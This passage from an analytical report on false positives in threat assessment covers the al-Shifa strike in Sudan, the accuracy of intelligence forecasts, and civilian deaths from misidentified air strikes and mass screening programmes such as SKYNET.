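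The reviewers proposed remedies for these weaknesses. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty asked the Navy to make the transponder equipment's listening zone follow the selected aircraft, and suggested missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones imitate airliners. Fogarty and Crist called for research on how stress affects crews.

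The Navy's main research response was the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which began around 1990. Its researchers studied how teams in combat information centers handle ambiguous aircraft, and developed team training and experimental displays. The displays showed an aircraft's history, so operators could see whether it was climbing, and presented the evidence for and against a threat together. This was meant to counter scenario fulfillment, since an operator who believed an aircraft was an F-14 would see the contrary evidence without having to look for it.

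Fogarty also pointed out a problem that better displays would not solve. The Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean, and in the narrow Gulf its weapons could reach farther and often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Patriot missile crews faced a similar problem over Iraq in 2003, when they shot down allied aircraft. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules themselves, but Crist ordered a correction to the instruction to assume at first that every track from Iran was an enemy.

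## The al-Shifa strike in Sudan, 1998

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. President Bill Clinton said that the factory was producing an essential ingredient of nerve gas and had links to Osama bin Ladin, the leader of al-Qaeda. Unlike the *Vincennes* attack, the strike hit its intended target, and the dispute has been about what the factory made and for whom.

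Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people and injuring about five thousand. *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes the discussions that followed in Washington. The day after the bombings, CIA director George Tenet told Clinton's senior advisers that terrorist leaders would soon gather at a camp near Khowst in Afghanistan. The advisers quickly agreed to fire missiles at the gathering, then debated whether to add targets in other countries. Two candidates, al-Shifa and a tannery that bin Ladin was thought to own, were in Sudan, where he had lived until 1996.

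The attack on the Afghan camps was partly retaliation, because the people in them belonged to the network that had bombed the embassies. The argument for hitting al-Shifa was that destroying the plant would make it less likely that bin Ladin had nerve gas for a later attack, whether or not the plant had any role in the bombings. Officials had worried about such an attack since 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway, and they had heard that bin Ladin wanted a "Hiroshima" with at least 10,000 casualties.

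In his letter to Congress, Clinton justified both strikes by citing an "imminent threat". There was good reason to expect more bombings, but the evidence of an imminent chemical attack was thin. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who had served on Clinton's National Security Council staff, defended the strike in The New York Review of Books in December 2001. In a footnote, they quoted Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, who wrote that the intelligence did not point to any specific plan by bin Ladin to use chemicals. By the definitions in the first section, the attack on al-Shifa was closer to preventive action than preemption.

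### The chain of inference

In April 2000 Clinton read that the CIA had disciplined staff for the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and asked whether the agency had picked the wrong target in Sudan as well. Richard Clarke, who ran counterterrorism policy at the White House, and Mary McCarthy, the National Security Council's senior director for intelligence programmes, drafted a reply for the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, to send. In this memorandum, *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target* (Clarke and McCarthy, 2000), they defended the choice of target but also explained the reasoning in enough detail to show how its parts depended on one another.

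The physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA operative had collected next to the plant. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA (O-ethyl methylphosphonothioic acid), a compound formed near the end of one process for making the nerve agent VX. Officials inferred from this that the plant was connected to VX.

The connection to bin Ladin was mainly through Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, the state body that oversaw the country's chemical weapons programmes. American intelligence agencies judged that al-Shifa was part of the corporation, which bin Ladin had funded substantially, and so "by inference" the plant was associated with him. Iraq was part of the argument because officials doubted that Sudan could make VX without foreign help. Iraq had told United Nations inspectors that it planned to make VX from EMPTA, and managers at al-Shifa had been in contact with officials of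 the Iraqi programme.

| Link | Evidence | Does it hold without the soil sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone handled a VX ingredient at the plant | EMPTA in the soil nearby | No |
| The plant belonged to the Military Industries Corporation | The soil sample, the corporation's work on chemical weapons and bin Ladin's funding of it | Hardly |
| Bin Ladin had ties to the corporation | Reports of his funding and of his closeness to Sudan's rulers | Yes, but they do not concern the plant |
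| Bin Ladin had a stake in the plant | Two informants, a shared house and the link through the corporation | In part |
| Iraq helped the plant to make VX | Contacts between officials, and Iraq's use of the EMPTA process | The contacts do |

The second row, the tie between the plant and the corporation, is the weak point. Clarke and McCarthy wrote that this tie "was inferred from the soil sample found adjacent to Shifa" and from the corporation's chemical weapons work and bin Ladin's links to it. Yet the same memorandum lists the soil sample and the plant's place in the corporation as separate reasons for thinking the strike was right.

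In the first section's example, a flag from a good source raises the chance that a site holds weapons from 5% to 49%. Suppose separate evidence that the site belongs to a chemical weapons corporation would multiply the odds by five. An analyst who counts both the flag and the membership reaches 83%. But if the membership is only deduced from the flag, it adds nothing, and the chance is still 49%, as it is with a copied report.

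Circular support also makes a belief harder to give up. If the laboratory later withdraws its result, the probability should return to 5%. But an analyst who has recorded the membership as a separate fact will remove only the laboratory's flag and still put the chance of weapons at 21%.

The argument from Bin Ladin's money was also circular. Analysts used his funding of the corporation to help place al-Shifa in it, then used al-Shifa's place in the corporation to connect the factory to him. But the funding did not show which factories the corporation ran, unless one already suspected that a particular factory was his. The Iraqi link was partly circular too. Al-Shifa had a contract to supply Iraq with veterinary drugs under a United Nations programme, although it never delivered them. Its contacts with Iraqi officials could therefore have been innocent, and they looked sinister mostly because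 of the EMPTA.

Some of the evidence linking bin Ladin to al-Shifa did not depend on the soil sample. A money manager for bin Ladin who had defected to Saudi Arabia in early 1998 said that bin Ladin had invested in al-Shifa, and another source said that he owned it. The plant's general manager lived in a Khartoum house where bin Ladin had once lived. These reports supported a financial tie, but bin Ladin had many businesses in Sudan and could have invested in a medicine factory without making weapons there.

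### One soil sample

Much therefore depended on the EMPTA, and the evidence for it was a single soil sample that one operative had collected and one laboratory had analysed. Rouhi (1999) wrote in *Analytical credibility*, a report for the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, that the CIA had supposedly collected the soil two months before the attack and analysed it a month later.

American officials said that EMPTA had no commercial use anywhere, but Mike Hiskey, a chemist at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times that such compounds were fairly well known in pesticides and herbicides (World Socialist Web Site, 1998). According to Democracy Now!'s *Empta*, a spokesperson for the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, also said that EMPTA had legitimate commercial uses.

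Pillar took a position between these. He wrote that EMPTA could conceivably exist for other reasons, but that none plausibly explained its presence at this spot. His claim is narrower than the official one, which was too strong, and is harder to dismiss. Pesticides could explain the finding only if someone nearby was making or using the right kind, and Germany's ambassador in Khartoum, who was defending the plant, reported that it did not make pesticides.

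The simpler explanations are more troublesome. The laboratory might have misidentified a related compound, or the operative might have mixed up or tampered with the soil. Benjamin and Simon concede that a lone operative could hardly prove that nobody had tampered with the soil, but argue that espionage cannot meet courtroom standards. That is a fair reply to a demand for legal proof, but an estimate of the false-positive rate should still include the chance of a mix-up.

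There was reason to be wary of sources in Sudan. In a House speech, *Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings*, Whitfield (1998) drew on the New York Times and recalled that the CIA had withdrawn more than 100 reports from an outside source about threats to Americans in Sudan because they were fabrications. The withdrawal came in January 1996, weeks after American diplomats and spies had left the country. Nothing connects that source to the soil sample, but the episode shows how little the agency could check.

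Pillar also noted that samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan did not contain EMPTA. This counts in the test's favour, because it suggests that the test did not flag every site. But sampling more sites also makes a false alarm more likely. If a test wrongly flags 5% of harmless sites, an agency that samples ten of them has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

Even an accurate detection of EMPTA would not have shown that the plant made it, because someone could have stored it nearby or spilled it in transit. Pillar wrote that the intelligence did not show what role, if any, al-Shifa had played in a VX programme, whether production, storage or transshipment.

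### The owner's tests

The plant's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned his own study after the strike. According to Rouhi, European laboratories tested samples from the ruins for EMPTA, its breakdown product EMPA, and 25 pesticides of the same chemical family. They found no EMPTA or EMPA.

The absence of EMPTA means little, because one laboratory that added it to Sudanese soil could recover less than 2% after five days. EMPA should last for years, so its absence is more significant. British scientists had found the equivalent residue of sarin in a Kurdish village four years after a chemical attack there.

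In a 2002 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Eric Reeves, a critic of the strike, cited Thomas Tullius, a Boston University chemist who had found no trace of EMPTA. Benjamin replied that Idris had paid for the work, that it was done months after firefighters and seasonal rains had washed the site, and that Tullius had neither visited Sudan nor published his findings. These are reasonable grounds for giving the tests less weight, but not for dismissing them. The Kurdish residue had survived four years of weather, though a sarin attack may have left far more residue than a small spill of EMPTA would. The owner's samples also came from the factory site, while the CIA's came from outside it.

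The quick decay also raises a question about the CIA's result. If EMPTA kept breaking down at the rate in the laboratory's test, half of it would be gone in less than a day and nearly all of it within a month. A month-old sample could contain a high level only if the soil started with a great deal or the operative stored the sample in a way that slowed the breakdown. Either is possible, and cold or dry storage might be enough. The CIA could have answered the question by publishing its storage records and results, or by giving part of the sample to another laboratory.

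### Doubts before the strike

McCarthy at first advised Berger to get "much better intelligence" on the plant before seriously considering any action against it. She called the link between bin Ladin and the plant "rather uncertain at this point". But on 5 August, two days before the embassy bombings, Clarke's staff had written that bin Ladin "almost certainly" had access to VX from a plant in Sudan. Senior State Department officials thought they had reached a similar view independently, but the 9/11 Commission concluded that both groups had probably relied on the same report.

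Attorney General Janet Reno had the most doubts of any senior adviser. She worried about attacking two Muslim countries at once, and later said she felt the "premise kept shifting". Even so, by the early hours of 20 August Clinton and all his principal advisers had agreed to hit al-Shifa.

Berger told the Commission that he had thought about what might happen if they spared the plant and someone used nerve gas in a New York subway two weeks later. In the terms of the first section, this made the feared loss (L) very large and the action threshold very low. The choice between the two Sudanese targets followed the same logic. Nobody feared an attack from the tannery, and Clinton dropped it because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Ladin much harm. Yet bin Ladin's ownership of the tannery was better supported than the claims about the plant, and a former al-Qaeda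 member later confirmed it in court.

The threshold argument does less to explain why the strike had to happen that day. The meeting at Khowst set the date for Afghanistan, but the factory was a fixed target. Waiting was risky, because an attack on the camps would have warned the factory's owners, who could have moved chemicals out. Still, the CIA had obtained one soil sample, and taking a second from the same spot would have been the obvious way to follow McCarthy's advice.

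The public statements were firmer than the evidence. An intelligence official at the Pentagon briefing said that the government knew "with high confidence" that the plant produced a VX precursor. The caption on the briefing photograph, reproduced in Pike's *Sudan* (1998), refers simply to "a chemical weapons plant". Benjamin and Simon acknowledge that the intelligence showed only the presence of EMPTA, not the manufacture of weapons. Within a day, officials had gone from finding traces in the soil to describing a weapons factory.

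### The defenders' case

Clinton, Berger, Tenet, Clarke and Vice President Al Gore all told the 9/11 Commission that they had judged correctly, and pointed to the soil sample. William Cohen, the secretary of defense in 1998 and the cabinet's only Republican, agreed in his 2004 testimony. He said intelligence officials had told him "it never gets better than this" for such a difficult target. He cited the ties to bin Ladin and Iraq, the physical evidence and extraordinary security during the plant's construction. But a British engineer who had been the plant's technical manager said the site was neither secret nor heavily guarded.

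Benjamin and Simon made the most careful defence of the strike. They argued that intelligence is always incomplete, and that reporters challenged each piece of evidence separately instead of asking what explained all of it. In their view, a president with these reports could not risk waiting after the embassy bombings. They also thought it implausible that an entire national security team would have joined in bombing a factory to distract the public from Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. The Commission found no reason to doubt the officials' word on this last charge.

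Clarke and McCarthy are right that several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but much of the case for al-Shifa rested on a single soil sample. They acknowledged "the somewhat inferential nature of our suspicions". McCarthy's signature on the memorandum carries some weight, because she had been a sceptic in 1998 and had accepted the choice of target by the time she signed. But the memorandum was not an outside review, since Clarke had supported the strike and the finished document was to go out in Berger's name.

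Benjamin and Simon also pointed to testimony that most reporters had ignored. In February 2001 Jamal al-Fadl, who had left al-Qaeda after stealing from bin Ladin, told a New York court that he had visited a building in the Hilat Koko district of Khartoum in 1993 or early 1994. Associates had told him that people there were trying to make chemical weapons for Sudan's government with al-Qaeda's help. Hilat Koko is a few miles from al-Shifa. Benjamin and Simon accepted that this meant the United States might have hit the wrong target, but thought it most plausible that both sites were involved and that EMPTA moved between them.

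Al-Fadl's account makes it more likely that someone in Khartoum was working on chemical weapons, but it is much weaker evidence against al-Shifa, which did not open until 1997. He was also repeating what others had told him and did not mention VX. If weapons work was going on at Hilat Koko, the EMPTA could have come from there, though someone would still have had to carry it to al-Shifa. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that earlier suspicions about Sudan had concerned mustard gas, not VX, and that al-Shifa was not among the sites named.

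Nobody now seriously disputes that the plant made large amounts of medicine, that the United States did not know who owned it, or that the only physical evidence was one soil sample. In 2004, after interviewing the officials and reading their papers, the 9/11 Commission wrote that "no independent evidence has emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment". It remains uncertain whether the soil contained EMPTA, how it got there if it did, and whether Idris had dealings with bin Ladin. The intelligence linking the plant to chemical weapons was probably a false positive, but this has not been proved.

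### A case that nobody could reopen

Sudan asked the United Nations Security Council to inspect the ruins. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States rejected the idea, refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the soil and did not publish its evidence. The Security Council did not take up the request. Human Rights Watch later wrote that Sudan seemed to have dropped the matter in pursuit of better relations. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for international inspections.

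Officials had reasons for secrecy. Benjamin and Simon explain that disclosing the sample endangered the operative and warned other governments to guard their plants. But a government can give the same explanation whether the case it is hiding is strong or weak. The Treasury froze Idris's assets after the strike and released them months later. Reporters took the release as an admission of error, while officials said they were unwilling to reveal further intelligence in court, and the release is consistent with either explanation.

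The government's case also changed as parts of it failed. An official statement printed in Disarmament Diplomacy had called al-Shifa a "Sudanese Government-controlled facility". Officials then learned that it belonged to Idris, a private owner they had not known about. This should have weakened the claim that the plant was part of a state corporation. Instead, unnamed officials began telling reporters that Idris was a front man for bin Ladin. Clarke and McCarthy later cited sources who said so, but added that a few others denied any link. The accusation may have been true, but agencies gathered these reports after their government had publicly committed itself, when everyone involved knew which answer would be welcome.

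There was also some dissent after the strike. In October 1999 the New York Times reported that analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau had told its head, Phyllis Oakley, that the CIA's evidence was inadequate. She asked them to check for intelligence they had not seen, and they found none. Her senior staff concluded that the case connecting the plant to bin Ladin or to chemical weapons was weak.

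Idris and his company first sued for $50 million under the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes. In a Supreme Court brief, *El-Shifa Pharm. v. United States*, Department of Justice lawyers described the plant as property that the president had determined to be enemy property. The claims court had already ruled that the owner of such a target has no right to compensation, so the determination that Idris called mistaken also prevented him from claiming for the mistake. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2004, adding that the suit would require judges to set standards for how certain a president must be of military intelligence, which is in effect an action threshold.

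A second suit sought damages for negligence and a retraction of the claims about terrorism. By the time the D.C. Circuit decided *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), Idris had dropped the claim for money and sought only declarations and a retraction. All nine judges ruled against him. Five held that courts may not judge the merits of a president's decision to attack a foreign target, and the other four would have dismissed the claims as legally insubstantial. The majority wrote that, in refusing to call the attack mistaken, "we do not mean to imply that the contrary is true". In Congress, a bill to compensate the victims and a resolution ordering an investigation both died in committee.

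### The cost of the lost medicines

The strike killed one guard, but the loss of the plant's medicines may have caused more deaths. Benjamin and Simon cite Michael Barletta, an arms control researcher who compiled press accounts, as reporting that the plant supplied 50 to 60% of Sudan's pharmaceutical needs. Its products included drugs for malaria and tuberculosis and a treatment for livestock parasites. The United States did not offer to make up the shortfall, and Benjamin and Simon thought it should have.

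Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador to Sudan at the time, wrote in 2001 that "several tens of thousands" of deaths seemed a reasonable guess, but said the number was difficult to assess. Other writers have often repeated the figure without that caution. A proper estimate would need death rates before and after the strike and data on how quickly imports replaced the factory's drugs. It would also have to separate the effects of the strike from those of Sudan's civil war and famine.

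The strike may also have caused deaths by disrupting aid. In September 1998 Human Rights Watch wrote to Clinton that relief agencies had evacuated American staff for fear of reprisals, and that relief for famine areas in the south had stopped as a result. Benjamin denied that Sudan had blocked aid in response to the strike. Both statements can be true, since agencies can withdraw without the government blocking aid.

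Losing the plant's medicines raises the probability of attack needed to justify the strike. Suppose the feared attack would have killed 10,000 people and destroying the plant would certainly have prevented it. Sudan would have lost the medicines whether or not the plant also made nerve agent, so on deaths alone the strike makes sense only if the probability of the attack exceeds the number of deaths from the strike divided by 10,000. If the strike kills one guard, the probability must exceed one in 10,000. If the lost medicines lead to 1,000 deaths, it must exceed 10%, and if they lead to 10,000, no probability is high enough. According to Benjamin and Simon, the CIA knew that al-Shifa made pharmaceuticals, but Berger and the cabinet never received that information.

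## How often such assessments are wrong

The *Vincennes* and al-Shifa cases show how false positives arise, but not how often. People know about these cases because they went wrong. Calculating an error rate requires the total number of assessments as well as the number of wrong ones, and hardly anyone outside government knows the total for secret work. Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist, wrote in Good Authority in 2018 that legislative inquiries and news investigations "expose assessment failures rather than the baseline of competence".

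Looking only at failures also makes it hard to learn what caused them. Both cases had dissenters, but dissent is a useful warning sign only if it is less common when an assessment turns out to be right, and inquiries rarely examine correct assessments. A list of famous errors may exaggerate how often agencies are wrong because it omits their correct assessments, or understate it because it omits mistakes that nobody can prove, possibly including al-Shifa.

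Most intelligence agencies do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021) in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. Outside researchers have had to build samples from archives, internal drafts, casualty files and leaked slides.

### Estimates of nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are a good subject for counting wrong assessments because agencies studied the same countries repeatedly and later events often showed which judgements were right, but the counts still conflict.

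Montgomery and Mount (2006), in *Misunderestimation*, studied American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They concluded that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly, mainly for policy reasons. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, a University of Chicago Magazine profile of Montgomery, reports nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery's main example was North Korea, where American warnings about uranium enrichment grew more ominous as relations worsened after 2000.

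That example also shows that such counts can change. When the profile appeared in 2010, Montgomery thought the enrichment claim dubious. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges. The programme existed, though the agencies may have been wrong about its timing and size.

Bollfrass used Cold War archives and documents that he had asked governments to declassify, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. By his calculation, American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and called the estimates of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion a major exception.

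*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and finds that close to 80% of the testable ones were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to analysts learning from their early failures.

Part of the conflict comes from what each author counts. Montgomery and Mount scored estimates about states thought to have tried to build a bomb, so many of their overestimates concern how fast or how far a programme had gone. Estimating that a real programme is three years from a bomb when it is ten years away is an overestimate, but not a false positive as this report uses the term. Their sample also leaves out the many countries that nobody suspected, and a false-positive rate can't be calculated without them.

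An agency can assess most countries correctly and still make many false accusations. Suppose ten of 100 countries have a weapons programme, and an agency accuses eight of them along with eight countries that do not. It is right about 90 countries, but half of its accusations are false.

Scoring assessments also takes judgment. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) describes a 1969 British report that predicted India would not develop a nuclear capability over the next five years. India tested a device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct, but a stricter scorer could call it a miss. American and British analysts overlooked a secret enrichment plant in Argentina, but they were right to see little sign that the government wanted a bomb.

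A minority of the American, British and West German assessments of these two countries were clear overestimates. Bollfrass found that agencies habitually inflated the danger only when they expected an arms race. Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, American analysts gave India a better than even chance of deciding to build weapons within a few years, and thought it could have about a dozen by 1970. No such arsenal appeared for two decades. The analysts' theory of how rivals behave was plausible, but it led them to overestimate how soon India would build weapons and how many it would have.

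Some overestimation was deliberate. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA history of its work on the Soviet Union, describes analysts who hedged toward the most plausible worst case because an underestimate could bring disaster, while they believed an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". This confuses the probability of a threat with the harm from missing it, and that harm can then be counted twice. Suppose analysts privately put a threat at 10%, and an official has already lowered his threshold for acting to 20% because the feared loss is large. If the analysts report 25% to be safe, he will act, although he would not have done so on their real estimate.

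### Scored forecasts

The most detailed data on the accuracy of ordinary intelligence work come from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts made by 15 analysts between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic assessment unit. In internal versions of their reports, they gave each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10. Experts from outside the division later recorded whether each event had happened.

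If a probability above 50% counts as a prediction that the event would happen, 94% of the forecasts were right. The analysts were mainly underconfident, especially on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Because they were consistently cautious, a simple rule that moved each number toward 0 or 10 cut the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. An agency can make this correction only if it records its forecasts and their outcomes.

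Mandel and Barnes excluded about 16% of the forecasts because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague to score, and about 20% of the rest because the outcome was ambiguous. To check whether this had made the analysts look more accurate than they were, they used the Brier score, the average squared error, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The score was 0.074 without the excluded forecasts. It worsened to 0.090 with the ambiguous cases and to 0.097 with the vague ones, which is still good.

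These results are encouraging about routine analysis, but they reveal little about rare threats. For a yes-or-no event with frequency q, the variance is q(1 − q). Mandel and Barnes report a variance of 0.24, so about 40% or about 60% of the events in their sample happened. If an analyst is right about 94% of the events that happen and 94% of those that do not, 91% of the analyst's positive predictions will be correct when the base rate is 40%, but only 14% when it is 1%.

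The questions may also have been easy. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), a reply in the same journal, pointed out that 96% of the forecasts concerned events less than a year away, and that over half earned nearly perfect scores. The raters could also have known the outcomes when they judged difficulty. Tetlock and Mellers gave the example of a rater who calls it easy to predict whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash fatally by a given date, because no clash occurred, when one "trigger-happy junior-officer" could have changed the answer. Brier scores also count false alarms and misses as equally bad, so an analyst whose only mistake was to miss the start of World War III would have an excellent score.

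Officials who use intelligence seem to err in the opposite direction from the Canadian analysts. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four advanced military education programmes serving more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, making 63,130 judgments in all. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

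Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were overconfident in both directions, but more so when they believed a statement (by 33 points) than when they doubted it (by 22). Friedman interprets this difference as a tendency to believe false claims. Its size could partly reflect which statements the survey included, though a separate experiment in the same study also suggested this tendency. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence.

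The officials answered quickly and from memory, whereas the Canadian analysts had to satisfy colleagues, managers and sceptical readers. Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition, not of finished analysis. But a decision to strike often depends on the intuition of someone reading a report in a hurry. If officials who feel 90% sure are right little more than half the time, a legal rule that demands near-certainty gives less protection than it appears to.

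### Strikes on the wrong people

Air strikes are closer to this report's subject because in each one somebody acts on an assessment. Azmat Khan's New York Times investigation (2021) used 1,311 of at least 2,866 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, which the Pentagon released after requests and lawsuits. Military reviewers had deemed 216 of the reports credible, meaning a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and found the exact point of impact, along with survivors and witnesses, at 35 of them.

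According to the military's records, mistaken identity played a part in 4% of the credible cases. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a law article that Khan co-wrote, reports that it was a major factor at 17% of the sites the Times visited and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries there. Both percentages rest on small numbers, since 4% of 216 cases is about nine and 17% of 60 sites would be about ten. The visited sites also may not be typical.

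Even so, the military's figure is probably too low. Its reviewers interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, and the command that approved a strike often reviewed it too. Reviewers who watch the same video as the people who chose the target are likely to repeat their mistake, a correlated error of the kind described in the first section. In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed what they took to be three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar in northern Syria and reported 85 fighters killed. The Times visited the site and found that the bombs had hit houses where villagers were sheltering and killed more than 120 of them.

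Both percentages describe only strikes already known to have harmed civilians, so neither is a false-positive rate. Estimating the rate for all strikes requires a sample that includes the ones nobody complained about. Khan and Anand Gopal tried to build such a sample in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017) and found that about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. That figure includes strikes that killed bystanders near real targets as well as those that killed people mistaken for fighters, so it is not a misidentification rate either.

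The military has had chances to count these errors. Its earlier lessons-learned studies in Afghanistan had identified mistaken identity as a leading cause of civilian deaths. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Defense University studied civilian casualties again, and Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, analysed the files as a group for the study. The final report left out almost all of his findings.

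The individual files show how people remained suspicious despite contrary evidence. Before a strike on two homes in Mosul in September 2015, observers saw men opening a gate for vehicles and took this for access control. They saw no weapons, but reviewers later did not consider this unusual because Islamic State fighters hid their weapons. North of Raqqa, a task force looking for an explosives factory saw white bags in a compound and assessed them as ammonium nitrate. It hit a truck leaving the compound, took what followed for secondary explosions, and on that basis got approval to strike three buildings. Reviewers found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions, and concluded that the compound was more likely a cotton gin.

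Watching a target for longer did not always prevent mistakes. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes a strike in Raqqa in December 2016 that killed at least seven civilians. Coalition forces had watched the building for six hours and thought the people there had weapons and tactical vests.

The best-known recent case is the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and American forces had intelligence reports of another possible attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Operators followed one such car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

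According to *“Mistakes” in War*, the military's investigation showed that its personnel had interpreted ordinary acts as signs of a plot. Ahmadi had loaded a package "gingerly", stopped at a Taliban checkpoint and shut a gate behind his car. These acts do little to distinguish a bomber from an aid worker. If the car's early movements gave it a 5% chance of carrying a bomb, and each of the three acts was 1.5 times as likely from a bomber as from an aid worker, the probability would rise only to 15%.

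Even a 15% chance that the target was a real threat could justify a strike if deaths were all that mattered. With ten people at risk from a mistaken strike and about 183 from another airport bombing, a strike would be expected to save lives if that chance were above about 5%. But the military's rule for identifying a target was "reasonable certainty", and its officials did not defend the strike as a risk worth taking. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first called it "righteous". The operators could also have kept watching the car, which had just pulled into a family courtyard.

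The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after reporters traced Ahmadi's day and his employer confirmed who he was. An Air Force inspector general blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. Few other strikes happen in a city where journalists can reach the site within days.

### Screening a whole population

In all these cases, analysts began with someone they already had some reason to suspect. Screening starts with everybody, so the base rate can be thousands of times lower, and even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

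In 2015 The Intercept published leaked slides about SKYNET, a National Security Agency program that searched the records of 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan for people who travelled and communicated like al-Qaeda couriers. In a test, one version of the program missed half the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of other users. A better version also missed half but wrongly flagged only 0.008%, which would be 4,400 of the 55 million phones. If 500 of the users were couriers, the better version would find 250 of them, and about 5% of its flags would be correct. The other version would wrongly flag 99,000 phones, and only about 0.25% of its flags would be correct.

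Even these rates were uncertain, because the agency had only seven known couriers to train and test the program on, far too few to measure a miss rate, as Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup explained in Ars Technica in 2016. One of the program's highest-scoring suspects was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Ladin. A journalist who travels to meet militants and calls their associates can look much like a courier. The slides do not show that the agency sent the list straight to people choosing drone targets, and an analyst checking a few hundred leads could have discarded many of the false ones.

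Under a European Union directive of 2016, police units compare air passengers' booking records with databases and with rules meant to detect terrorists and serious criminals. The European Commission reported in 2020 that automated processing had flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and that police units had passed on 0.11% to the authorities after individual review, which means reviewers rejected about four in five of those flagged. The European Court of Justice gave a slightly worse figure in a 2022 judgment, finding that at least five in six automated matches in 2018 and 2019 had proved incorrect on review. A confirmed hit means only that a reviewer found the match worth pursuing, so the share of flagged passengers who had done anything wrong is likely to be lower than the share passed on.

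These systems catch some real suspects, and a second look at a booking record barely inconveniences the passenger, so a low positive predictive value is tolerable here, though it would not be for a missile strike. In its 2008 report *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, however, the US National Research Council judged that identifying terrorists automatically by data mining was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Banks can detect fraud with similar methods because they have many confirmed frauds to learn from, and a wrongly blocked card is easy to restore. Known terrorists are few, differ from one another and try to look ordinary. The Council did see a use for data mining in helping investigators follow up suspects they already had.

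### One true alarm and three false ones

Some suspicions that led to preemptive or preventive action have proved right. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American analysts had noticed the building earlier without knowing what it was. In the spring of 2007 Israel shared photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor vessel much like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. The photographs and satellite pictures were unlikely to be wrong in the same way, and analysts could compare the design with that of a known reactor.

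American agencies were highly confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. In his memoir, President George W. Bush recalls telling the Israeli prime minister that he could not attack a sovereign country unless his agencies called it a weapons programme. Israel required less certainty and bombed the building. Syria denied that it was a reactor and cleared the site, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found processed uranium there in 2008, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Israel was thus right about the building and its capability, although Syria's intent was never established beyond dispute.

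The nuclear powers have also had false alarms that did not lead to an attack. On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a large Soviet attack appeared on live American warning displays. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the displays show incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing and differed between headquarters. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected no attack.

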